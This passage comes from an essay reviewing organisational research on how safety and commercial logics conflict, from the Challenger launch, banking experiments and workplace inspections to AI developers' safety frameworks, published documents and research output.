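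Los Andes instead hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them to serve both aims (Battilana, 2018, *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*). These recruits had no earlier profession to defend against their colleagues. Battilana and Dorado argue that such an organisation needs a common identity that balances its logics, because otherwise staff form subgroups around each one and the combination may become untenable. They see hiring and socialisation, meaning the training and daily contact through which newcomers learn what the organisation expects, as the crucial early ways to create that identity.

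They also conclude that these policies can reduce the tension only so far. An employer that hires inexperienced staff has to teach them the work. Two banks are also a small basis for a general lesson, and they differed in more than hiring. According to Battilana's later account, Los Andes gave the same employees and units responsibility for social and commercial work, with one incentive system for both. Its loan officers may have got along because their pay gave them no reason to quarrel. The quarrel at Banco Solidario also doesn't prove that its social purpose suffered. The bank's average loan grew in its early years, but it continued to lend small amounts to very small businesses.

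Other organisations have used experienced people with less trouble. Battilana describes an American natural foods chain where some managers already valued both profit and social aims, and helped more single-minded colleagues work together. In French firms that employ the long-term unemployed, social workers wanted time for counselling, while production supervisors wanted the same hours spent on the line. The firms that did well on both social and financial measures kept the two roles separate but held regular meetings where both groups discussed each trade-off until they agreed. Battilana and her colleagues call these meetings "spaces of negotiation".

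Martin and colleagues are more sceptical about hiring. They think attempts to recruit or train staff without a prior affiliation are likely to fail, and may even do harm, in public services, where clinicians and managers have to remain distinct to be credible. Ashover's leader had trained as a nurse and worked as a manager, so she understood both logics. That helped her save the service, but she had less freedom than the hospital physicians, who knew less about management but had managers on their side.

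A developer that recruits safety researchers who already worry about AI, and product managers from ordinary software companies, resembles Banco Solidario more than Los Andes. If it instead hired graduates with no strong views and trained them itself, as Los Andes did, it would probably have fewer arguments about launch dates, but those arguments may be useful. An engineer whose employer taught her what counts as a serious test result may not notice if that standard is too low, and colleagues trained the same way won't point it out.

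### Following the rules to disaster

That danger is central to Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the closest match among these studies to a conflict between safety and a launch date. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold.

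Many people concluded that NASA managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan, a sociologist who studied misconduct in organisations, began with a similar suspicion. After studying NASA's internal documents and transcripts of official investigators' interviews, and interviewing participants herself, she rejected the idea that managers had broken the rules. In her account, engineers and managers had come to accept a dangerous flaw by following NASA's procedures for years.

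She called this process the normalisation of deviance. "Deviance" here means a departure from what the engineers had originally expected of the design, which was that hot gas would not damage the rings. Vaughan found a sequence that the people working on the boosters repeated as new damage appeared:

1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as a scorched ring in a booster recovered after a flight.
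2. They formally acknowledged that the risk had increased, which obliged them to deal with it.
3. They reviewed the evidence, using tests and calculations.
4. They concluded that the risk was acceptable, and recorded this in an official decision.
5. The shuttle flew.

The first damage of this kind appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers tested deliberately damaged rings and found that they still sealed with deeper erosion than any seen in flight. They also relied on a second ring behind the first. They reasonably concluded from the evidence they had that the damage was acceptable, but this changed the standard from no erosion to erosion within a limit. They compared damage on later flights with the new standard, and when a shuttle returned safely, their analysis looked sound.

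The signs then became worse. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that hot gas had passed the first ring. On a flight that April, the first ring in one joint burned through and the second was damaged. NASA formally constrained further launches, but the responsible manager waived the constraint for each flight that followed. Vaughan points out that these waivers, which can look like broken rules to an outsider, followed a procedure that required a documented technical justification.

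She gives two further reasons why nobody stopped the sequence. The first, which she calls the culture of production, is that NASA and its contractors had limited budgets and tight schedules, and staff had come to regard compromises among cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering. The second, structural secrecy, is that the division of work kept people from seeing the whole problem even when nobody was hiding anything. Senior officials received short summaries, and each warning reached them with an explanation of why the risk was acceptable.

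On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the forecast by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (about 12°C), the temperature of the January 1985 launch. NASA managers objected that gas had also passed a ring on a much warmer flight. The engineers believed that cold made the rings slower to seal, but they couldn't quantify the effect. NASA usually required numbers, and the engineers shared that standard. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation after a private discussion in which one executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

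That remark sounds like a commercial logic overruling a safety logic, and Vaughan doesn't deny that schedule and money mattered. But she claims they had their main effect earlier, by shaping what everyone learned to regard as normal. By January 1986, an engineer who objected had to argue against a long record of official decisions, some of which he had helped to write. If she is right, a stricter demand to follow procedure would not have saved the crew.

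Like other research that starts from a disaster, Vaughan's study of one accident can't show how often accepting anomalies leads to harm, or how someone involved could recognise a bad case in time. Engineers in every complex industry find anomalies, analyse them and decide that they can live with them, and usually nothing terrible follows. Vaughan also relied partly on what people said after the deaths, when they had reason to present themselves as conscientious, though she could check their accounts against documents from before the accident. Her findings gained some support from a second case at the same organisation in 2003, when investigators of the loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling insulating foam in much the same way.

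### What carries over to AI developers

Vaughan's sequence transfers most easily, because it requires only repeated releases and a team that has to explain anomalies. Suppose an evaluation team expects a model never to give usable instructions for attacking a water plant, then finds three failures in 500 runs. The team investigates, decides that an attacker would need expert knowledge anyway, and approves the release. For the next model, it compares the failures with three in 500 instead of zero, so five would look like a small change. An auditor who checked only for broken rules would find nothing, because nobody has skipped a test or lied.

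Such drift would be harder to prove at an AI developer than at NASA. Vaughan could call it deviance because the booster's designers had written down what the O-rings were supposed to do. AI developers have fewer settled standards for how often a model may fail, and a team that never stated its expectations can't show that they have changed. In principle, a team could easily fix this by recording before each test which result would stop the release, and by keeping the old figures unchanged. An outsider could then compare the figures across several models.

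Technology also changes faster in AI. The shuttle flew with essentially the same booster joint for almost five years, so engineers had some reason to treat earlier flights as evidence about the next one. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in untested ways, so a record of safe releases is weaker evidence that the next will be safe. Speed also affects the remedies. The hospital planners had years to learn what budget holders wanted, whereas an evaluation team may find that the product, the tests and the managers have all changed since its last dispute.

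Unlike most of the professionals in the health-care and court studies, AI safety engineers are not licensed, so they may have less room to insist on their own logic than those studies suggest. But a licence does not always protect a professional's work. The family doctor in Bolbourne lost her service even though she kept her licence. The loan officers and Thiokol's engineers are better comparisons for staff at AI companies, because their authority depended much more on their employers.

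The Bolivian banks had an advantage that few AI developers share. Their customers were also the people they meant to help, so one well-judged loan could serve both commercial and social aims. Battilana warns that organisations whose customers and beneficiaries are different people can't combine commercial and social work as fully. For example, a water utility that buys a model negotiates with the developer's sales team, but the households that drink the water don't. Spaces of negotiation may suit this situation better than the blank-slate hiring of Los Andes, provided that someone in the meeting has the standing to speak for the households and can't be outvoted every time.

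## Experiments and large samples: cause, and whether safety costs output

The two Bolivian banks differed in several ways at once, so nobody can say which difference prevented conflict at Los Andes. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. If people face the same payoffs and only the words used to present the task differ, any change in conduct must come from the words. Large samples help show whether firms that protect people better do worse as businesses, which a handful of cases can't settle.

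### One game with two names

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told half the players that it was called the Community Game and the other half that it was called the Wall Street Game, and kept everything else the same.

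Players of the Community Game cooperated far more. The difference in the first round was 30 to 40 percentage points or more, according to a 2012 blog summary of the paper. Cooperation then fell under both names as players retaliated against defections, but it stayed higher in the Community Game. Most players of the Wall Street Game also finished with fewer points, according to a teaching note from Mitchell Hamline School of Law (2024).

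The researchers had also asked people who knew the players to predict what each would do, using residential assistants for the students and flying instructors for the pilots. Their ratings did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected. The raters also underestimated the effect of the name, expecting it to shift cooperation by only 15 to 20 points even when the researchers drew their attention to it.

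This counts against the idea that an employer can secure good conduct just by hiring people known for it. It isn't conclusive, because an instructor who can't predict a pilot's first move in an unfamiliar game may still know well how he behaves over a year of flying.

The experiment comes close to the test that a claim about logics requires, because it changed the meaning of the situation while keeping the payoffs the same. An economist could still object that the name changed what players expected of each other. In a game of several rounds, cooperating can earn a player more points if the other is likely to return the favour, and someone who hears "community" may expect that. Players could then cooperate without any new view of what is proper. But shared expectations are part of what a logic is supposed to supply. An engineer who believes her colleagues will back a delay has a better reason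 to ask for one, even if her pay and convictions are unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a label can change conduct without any change in the rules, but not how much of that effect came from beliefs about others.

Unlike Liberman and colleagues, Glaser, Fast and colleagues (2016) studied institutional logics. They propose that people store logics in memory as networks of schemas, or learned patterns for interpreting a situation, and that a cue can activate one network in place of another. They call this "institutional frame switching" and report two experiments on how one such schema shapes action. The idea would explain how McPherson and Sauder's court staff could argue from efficiency in one case and rehabilitation in the next. It is harder to extend to a launch meeting, where a release date and an alarming test result may be on the same page and cue both logics at once.

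### Bankers reminded of their work

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, went beyond labelling a game and tested people who had absorbed the norms of a real business. Their subjects were 128 employees of a large international bank, with an average of 11.5 years in the industry. Their study drew on the economics of identity, in which a person has several identities, each with its own norms, and follows the norms of whichever identity is most on her mind. This is close to the claim that people draw on different logics in different settings.

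The researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of two short questionnaires. One asked about work, for example "At which bank are you presently employed?" The other asked about topics like how much television the person watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Before each toss, they knew whether heads or tails would win about $20. They received their winnings only if they had won at least as much as a randomly drawn participant in a pilot study. This rule was meant to mimic competition in banking.

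Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but the group's total can be used to estimate how much lying there was. The 61 employees who had answered questions about work made 610 tosses, so honest reports would have included about 305 wins. They reported wins on 58.2% of tosses, or about 355. If nobody reported a win as a loss, they reported about 50 of the 305 losing tosses, or 16%, as wins. On the same assumption, if people misreport a share *m* of their losing tosses, their reported rate of wins is 0.5 + 0.5*m*. Setting this equal to 0.582 gives *m* = 0.164.

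The control group reported 51.6% wins, so the same formula gives about 3%, which could easily be due to chance. The 16% is a share of losing tosses, not of people. In a separate calculation, Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of the employees reminded of their work cheated.

The reminder may have had this effect because it made people think of bonuses. If so, it should have affected traders and asset managers more than staff in support units such as human resources, where competitive pay is less common. Cohn and colleagues found no such difference. Of everything in their study, this comparison comes closest to separating a norm from an incentive, but it is weak evidence. Dividing 128 people by unit and questionnaire leaves about 30 in each group, so only a very large difference would have been visible.

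They also found no sign that the reminder made people more competitive or made bank employees expect more cheating from one another. It did make the employees agree more strongly that financial success determines social status (4.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 in the control group). This fits the market column of Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury's table, where people pay attention to status in the market. Employees who agreed more strongly also reported more wins.

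The researchers repeated the experiment with employees from other industries to check whether the effect was specific to banking. They also asked students questions about banks to test whether just thinking about money makes people cheat. Neither group reported significantly more wins after the reminder.

The employees from other industries reported 59.8% wins without a reminder of their jobs, slightly more than the bankers reported with one. So the bankers began as unusually honest and, once they thought about work, behaved about as well as everyone else. The comparison is rough because the groups differed in other ways, but it fits a lapse to the ordinary standard at least as well as it fits the usual summary, that banking culture makes people dishonest. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, also disputes the original interpretation and argues that the data allow another.

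### The attempt to repeat the result

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran nearly the same experiment with 768 commercial bankers at two institutions, one in Asia Pacific and one in the Middle East (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*). The table shows their results beside the original ones.

| Group | People | Wins reported, control | Wins reported after reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
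| Cohn and colleagues: bank employees | 128 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Cohn and colleagues: other employees | 133 | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Cohn and colleagues: students asked about banks | 222 | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Rahwan and colleagues: Asia Pacific bankers | 620 | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Rahwan and colleagues: Middle East bankers | 148 | 54.9% | 56.9% |

Both new groups of bankers reported more wins after the reminder, but neither increase was statistically significant. FORRT, a register of replication attempts, lists this attempt as failed.

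"Failed" is a little too strong, because chance could account for the difference between the two studies. The original effect was about two thirds of a win in ten tosses, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 1.3 wins, based on a rough calculation from the means and standard deviations in the two papers. For the Asia Pacific bankers, the effect was a tenth of a win, with a range from about −0.2 to +0.4. The larger study therefore makes an effect of the original size unlikely at that bank, but the ranges overlap. If all three samples measured the same thing, the best combined estimate would be around a fifth of a win, and its range would still include zero.

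The studies may not have measured the same thing. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports that Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks. Only two took part, both commercial banks. Many of the others were worried about adverse findings, and the researchers expect that only banks with a sound culture agreed.

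Cohn and colleagues made the same point in their reply, as Ritter (2019) reports in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*. They noted that their own bank had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes, and that banks with such a history were less likely to let staff participate. They added that their bank did trading and investment, and concluded that the new results couldn't show whether the original finding applied to other institutions or countries.

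The reply is reasonable, but if the effect appears only at banks with a bad culture, and those banks refuse to take part, nobody can check the original claim. In their summary for the University of Zurich, Cohn and colleagues do report statistically similar results from 80 employees of other banks, though they add that they can't generalise to the whole industry.

Small differences in method matter less than one might expect. The later study offered a smaller prize, about $14 a toss, and told participants that it was about "norms and attitudes among professionals", whereas the original introduction mentioned life satisfaction. Rahwan and colleagues tested both kinds of introduction on 925 online workers and found no difference in reported wins. A bigger worry is that the reminder may not have worked in the Middle East. Participants there completed word puzzles designed to reveal whether banking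 was on their minds, and those who had answered questions about work found no more banking words than the others. The test may have been at fault, since many filled in "_ _ oker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove. The puzzles did show an effect in the Asia Pacific sample, which is larger.

The experiments give good reason to think that a cue can change behavior even when payoffs stay the same. The evidence that a commercial identity in particular makes people less honest is much weaker. The size of a cue's effect also seems to vary greatly with the setting. A cue lasts only minutes, whereas staff live with a company's logics for years and may stop noticing them or come to depend on them.

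An AI developer could run a modest version of the test itself by showing reviewers the same evaluation result, randomly headed either "launch readiness" or "hazard review", and counting how many in each group recommend a delay. If the heading made no difference, the claim that the company's two logics lead its reviewers to different recommendations would look doubtful. An outsider comparing companies would face the selection problem again, because developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline to take part.

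### Inspections in California

The coin-toss experiment was designed so that participants could earn more by being dishonest. In a firm, whether safety and commerce conflict depends on how protecting people affects costs and sales. The best causal evidence on this comes from workplace inspections.

Simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would mislead, because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint. The inspected workplaces would look more dangerous even if inspections helped. They might also improve afterwards even if inspections did nothing, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by an ordinary one. AISP (2014) warns that matching and regression can produce highly inaccurate estimates in this situation.

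California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, also chose some workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. According to Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), all belonged to single-plant firms, so the researchers could link a firm's results to what happened at one site.

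The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the controls and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. Levine (2012) reported these figures in testimony to the US Congress and said the researchers had found no discernible damage to firms' survival, sales or credit ratings, and no effect on employment or wages.

The finding of "no discernible damage" doesn't rule out a small increase in business failures, which are uncommon enough that a comparison of 818 workplaces could miss it. Still, the random choice makes it hard to argue that the safer firms were simply better run, which is the usual objection to claims that safety pays. The result also challenges the view that firms already look after their own interests. If fewer injuries saved money at no noticeable cost, employers could have acted before an inspector arrived. Perhaps they had overlooked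 some hazards, or nobody with authority had thought them worth attention. A logic can have that effect too, since it influences what people notice as well as giving them reasons to act.

### Survival in Oregon

In *The tension between worker safety and organization survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They found that those with safe workplaces were, in general, less likely to survive and survived for less time. The organisations with the best prospects of survival gained most from not providing a safe workplace. These were the older and larger ones, according to an Oregon State University news release, *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020).

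What this result means depends on how the researchers defined safety and survival. According to Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity*, they judged safety by a firm's history of claims for disabling injuries and counted a firm as surviving while it continued to operate, even under a new owner. A firm sold in distress could therefore still count as a survivor.

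The main difficulty is that Pagell and colleagues observed which firms were safe and could not assign safety at random. A firm that lasts 20 years has more years in which somebody can be hurt than one that closes after three. A firm with a full order book may work its staff harder, injure more of them and survive because of the orders. Researchers can adjust for age, size and industry, but no adjustment removes every difference of this kind. According to the release, the data can't explain why firms with claims were more likely to survive. But the researchers claim that their data refute the general idea that improving safety improves profits, and they conclude that the market alone won't produce safe workplaces.

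### Why both results can be right

Levine and colleagues estimated the effect of a single inspection on an ordinary workplace. Pagell and colleagues compared firms that injure people with firms that don't. They measured different things, and both findings could hold for the same firm.

Safety measures can help a business up to a point, beyond which further measures can make it less competitive. Suppose a bakery has an unguarded slicing machine. A $200 guard prevents most of the cuts and soon pays for itself through lower insurance costs. If an inspector makes the owner buy one, injuries fall with no detectable harm to the business. The remaining injuries come from lifting sacks, burns and tired people on the night shift. To prevent nearly all of them, the owner would have to install new machinery and hire more staff. A rival bakery that buys the guard but tolerates the other injuries has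 lower costs and may outlast hers.

In Goodrick and Reay's constellations framework, the relation between the two logics can be facilitative for the first improvements and competitive for later ones. The far end of this range appears in the news release on the Oregon research, which reports that firms are right to think that preventing all harm costs more than allowing some. The release adds that some businesses are both safe and competitive, though they aren't the norm. Other differences between the Oregon and California studies may also help explain their results. The Oregon data cover a quarter of a century, long enough for a small yearly cost to decide which firms survive, and only the California comparison is causal.

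If this reading is right, a general claim that safety is good or bad for business is not very useful. Researchers would need to say how much safety a firm already has and how much work or lost usefulness the next improvement would involve. One example is the model that helps to attack a water plant's control system. Training it to refuse the direct request takes almost no work, and no utility would object. Finding every way to split the request into harmless-looking steps could take months, and a model trained to refuse anything suspicious would also refuse the utility's own engineers. A developer can therefore sincerely report that its early safety work fit its commercial goals and still face a conflict over the next improvement.

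### Who gets hurt

None of these samples comes from AI developers, and the people injured are the firm's own staff. An employer has commercial reasons to prevent such injuries, because injured workers miss work, complain to an inspector, leave, or file claims that raise its insurance costs. Even so, the less safe firms in Oregon tended to last longer.

The harms from an AI model fall largely on outsiders, such as the households that drink the water, and no insurance scheme automatically charges the developer for them. Unless courts, regulators or customers make the developer bear the cost, it has weaker commercial reasons to prevent such harms than a sawmill has to prevent lost fingers. In this respect, the conflict between safety and commercial goals should be sharper in AI than in Oregon.

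Publicity could have the opposite effect. A sawmill's injuries rarely reach the national news, while a developer could lose large customers or face new regulation after one well-publicised failure. Nobody can tell from data on workplace injuries which effect is larger. It would also be hard to find out by using the same methods in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, and the worst harms they worry about are rare or have never happened. Levine and colleagues could compare hundreds of similar workplaces in which injuries were fairly common.

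The inspection method would transfer to AI developers better than the findings would. A regulator, or a developer's own audit team, could pick some releases at random and repeat their safety tests. Staff couldn't predict which releases the auditors would check, and random selection would allow a fair estimate of whether the audits changed anything.

### What staff think will win

Inspections and insurance records reveal little about what people inside a firm believed would happen if they stopped work. Psychologists study this as safety climate, the perception staff share of how much safety really counts, especially when it conflicts with speed. Suppose two warehouses have the same manual, and in each a worker halts a conveyor to free a jammed box. If one supervisor thanks the worker and the other asks why the lorry left late, the two staffs will soon differ on how seriously to take the manual.

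Researchers usually measure safety climate with questionnaires. Meta-analyses, which combine many such surveys, generally link a better climate to safer behaviour and, less strongly, to fewer accidents. The link with behaviour is partly suspect because the same person often rates both the climate and her own conduct, and someone in a good mood may rate both highly. Climate can affect accidents, but accidents can also affect how staff rate the climate, since those who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to think less of their employer's commitment to safety. And in a good climate people may report accidents they would otherwise hide, so the recorded number could rise while the true number falls.

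Measures of safety climate can't separate a logic from incentives, because staff judge the climate mostly by what managers praise, punish and promote. This limits their use as a direct measure of which logic has priority. Scores can also be high in a dangerous organisation. The engineers in Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch had followed NASA's safety procedures for years, and many of them might have honestly said in a survey that safety came first.

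Survey questions about events would reveal more at an AI developer than questions about attitudes. Staff could describe the last time an unexplained test result threatened a launch date, what happened to the date, and what happened to the person who raised the problem. If safety and product staff gave different answers about the same launch, the company would have no shared climate to measure, and an average score would hide the disagreement.

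## What company documents show about the place of safety

An outsider can't run that survey inside a frontier developer, but anyone can read the safety policies, blog posts and research papers that the companies publish. Some describe who decides whether a model is ready. This evidence is easy to get, but the people who write the documents have good reason to make safety look important.

### Hybrid and hijacked logics

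Sarkar and Faik offer a method for finding the logics behind a developer's decisions about how its models should behave. One of the three ways to apply it is to match decisions against the table of ideal types. For example, a developer may need people to rate a model's answers. Turning to the communities the model will affect and treating their judgement as legitimate fits a community logic, while buying the ratings from a contractor fits a market logic.

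Another way is to decide beforehand which phrases belong to which logic, then count them. Sarkar and Faik, for example, assign "return on investment" to the corporation and "fairness metrics" to the profession. The analyst can also interview and observe people and derive the categories from what they say and do. Public documents are enough for matching and counting, but interviews and observation require access to staff.

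Finding two logics in a company doesn't show that both guide its decisions. In a hybrid logic, both guide decisions and shape the company's criteria, routines and lines of accountability. In a hijacked logic, people use the language of a second logic to persuade others but make decisions according to the dominant one. For example, a developer might announce a feature as "safer" when the launch meeting discussed only whether it would sell.

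Intentions are hard to observe, so Sarkar and Faik first discard decisions that can't help tell the two cases apart. Under a procedural constraint, a law or operating procedure rules out the second logic. A developer can't let the public vote on content that a statute prohibits, for example, so the lack of a vote is not a sign of hijacking. Under a definitional constraint, the second logic makes no sense for the decision, as with public deliberation over the numerical settings of a training run. Both exclusions come from McPherson and Sauder's drug court study. Sarkar and Faik leave out that study's third limit, people's own dispositions. This is reasonable for judging a company, but an analyst would need to restore the limit to judge individual staff.

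The procedural exclusion also needs care, because a company writes many of its own procedures. If a developer's release procedure gives safety staff no say over launches, an analyst who excludes launches as "constrained" loses her best evidence. She should probably exclude only decisions constrained from outside the company.

For the decisions that remain, Sarkar and Faik propose three indicators:

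- **Durability:** whether the second logic persists over a long period or appears only when it is useful.
- **Integration:** whether it shapes core practices, such as evaluation and accountability, or only a few isolated decisions.
- **Conflict resolution:** whether the company has a coherent way to handle clashes between the logics, such as separate roles with clear responsibilities.

A developer could do well on durability and integration and still fail on conflict resolution, the indicator that matters to the engineer who wants two more weeks before a launch. Its safety team might have existed for four years and contributed to every launch file, while nobody had decided what to do when a bad test result conflicts with a fixed launch date.

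Sarkar and Faik apply the method only to a hypothetical university that buys an AI tutoring system, and they say that a real case would need a separate study. They classify the university's professional and market logics as a hybrid. Their evidence of durability is the long contract with the vendor, which shows that the purchase will last but doesn't show that professional judgement will. Their evidence of integration is the market pressure behind the purchase, which is weak evidence about the professional logic. The university also publicly describes the system as a complement to human tutors, while its internal plans mention savings on graduate labour. Another analyst could fairly classify this as hijacking. If careful readers can disagree about an invented case, a real company will be even harder to classify.

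### What the companies mean by "safety"

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They collected the documents by searching the companies' websites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "safety", and finished in July 2025. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language makes some people's authority seem natural.

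An analysis of documents from three AI companies found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who would answer for actual harm. Google tells users how to behave and advises governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic asks for regulation that is "as surgical as possible". All three describe safety as a continuing process of testing, release and correction.

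OpenAI also claims that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence on society. This is a clear example of a higher-order logic that reconciles competition with safety. If the claim is true, the relation is facilitative, meaning that competing helps safety. But the same argument would justify almost any effort to stay ahead, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would give up for safety.

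De and colleagues acknowledge that they saw no internal documents and can describe only how the companies communicate. Because they searched for words related to safety and removed marketing material, their collection also can't show how much weight the companies give safety relative to sales. Their interpretation is hard to refute because they see both invitations to collaborate and resistance to regulation as ways for companies to keep authority. Their finding about accountability is more reliable, since another reader can check the same pages for a named person or a penalty.

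*Competing visions of ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in OpenAI's output from December 2015 to July 2025. Some form of "ethics" appeared in 16 of 424 website articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). In 2024, the website articles contained 687 mentions of safety, 386 of risk and seven of ethics. The article that mentioned ethics most often announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. "Alignment", the work of making a model act as its developers intend, barely appeared on the website before 2019 but reached 57 mentions by 2022.

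These are yearly totals, so part of any rise may reflect more articles. Comparisons within one year avoid that problem, and in 2024 "safety" appeared almost a hundred times as often as "ethics". The phrases around "safety" give some idea of what OpenAI means by it. Early articles mention a "concrete safety problem", while later ones mention safety testing, safety checks and a safety and security committee.

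Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics washing, or using ethics to improve its reputation without accepting limits on what it does. They add that the emphasis on safety favours staff who work on technical risk and compliance over people with other expertise, but they have no data on hiring, budgets or promotions to test this. The charge of ethics washing also fits awkwardly, because OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics". The researchers could reply that "safety" now serves the same purpose, but to show that, they would need evidence of decisions in which the talk of safety made no difference, which word counts don't provide.

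Their results for "policy" show how counting words can misidentify a logic. The word was common in OpenAI's output in 2017 and 2018, became rarer, and returned in 2023. In the earlier period, OpenAI's researchers were writing about reinforcement learning, in which a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. The later uses mostly concern governance and compliance. An analyst who had assigned the word to the state logic would wrongly conclude that OpenAI was already preoccupied with government in 2017.

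### Safety frameworks and the people who work under them

In a safety framework, a developer states which model capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

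Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, meaning attention to risk in everyday work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%. It committed to making risk part of the daily work of engineers and product managers, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security, and xAI scored the same for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. These marks are generous. Security training, for example, teaches staff to protect a model from theft but doesn't teach them to question a launch date.

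Scores for speaking up varied more widely.

| Company | Score | What the framework offers staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, planned protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if a report concerns the officer in charge |
| G42 | 90% | Defined channels, anonymous reports and a promise to deal with them promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
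| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government about imminent threats to the public |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation |

Nearly all the others scored 10% or lower. G42's score deserves some caution because SaferAI, which ran the evaluation, had helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

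Anthropic's anonymous channel was for reporting failures to comply with the policy. The engineers in Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch would have had little to report through it, because their colleagues had followed the rules. Staff who think a test is too weak or a limit is too high would also have little to report. Anthropic partly addressed this by also committing not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, but going public is a drastic step for someone who only wants a better test.

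The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and 10 of the 12 scored at least 50% on that criterion. Executives usually make the final decision. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer did so. OpenAI's leaders could decide without its Safety Advisory Group, though the board could reverse their decisions. This is corporate authority, in the terms of the ideal-type table. Executives hear from safety specialists, but expertise alone doesn't give those specialists the power to stop a launch. No company scored above 50% for having people whose role is to challenge management's decisions.

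Some frameworks also make safeguards depend on what competitors do. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. It said it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind added a comparable provision in version 3.0 of its framework.

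These clauses could reflect commercial logic inside a safety policy, since they let a company relax its safeguards when a rival makes progress. They could also reflect safety logic, since strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if an equally dangerous model exists without them. A company motivated by the safety argument should invoke the clause just as readily when the rival's model doesn't threaten its sales.

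### What corporate researchers publish

A research paper is somewhat better evidence of what a company does than a policy is, because someone had to do the research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

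Corporate safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in university research. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for topics where they expected high risks once a product is in use. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with any of these topics. The table shows four of the eight topics, each as a share of the group's total output. The counts are adjusted for authorship, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.

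| Topic | Companies (1,527 papers) | Universities (3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Influence on users, such as persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |

The companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Customers notice wrong answers, so there are both safety and commercial reasons to work on accuracy. The companies wrote about misinformation, which largely harms people who never bought the product, at about a third of the universities' rate. On persuasion there was hardly any difference. The accuracy and misinformation results are what one would expect if the companies chose topics for commercial reasons. However, the numbers are small, and the gap on medical topics may simply reflect the fact that several of the universities have medical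 schools.

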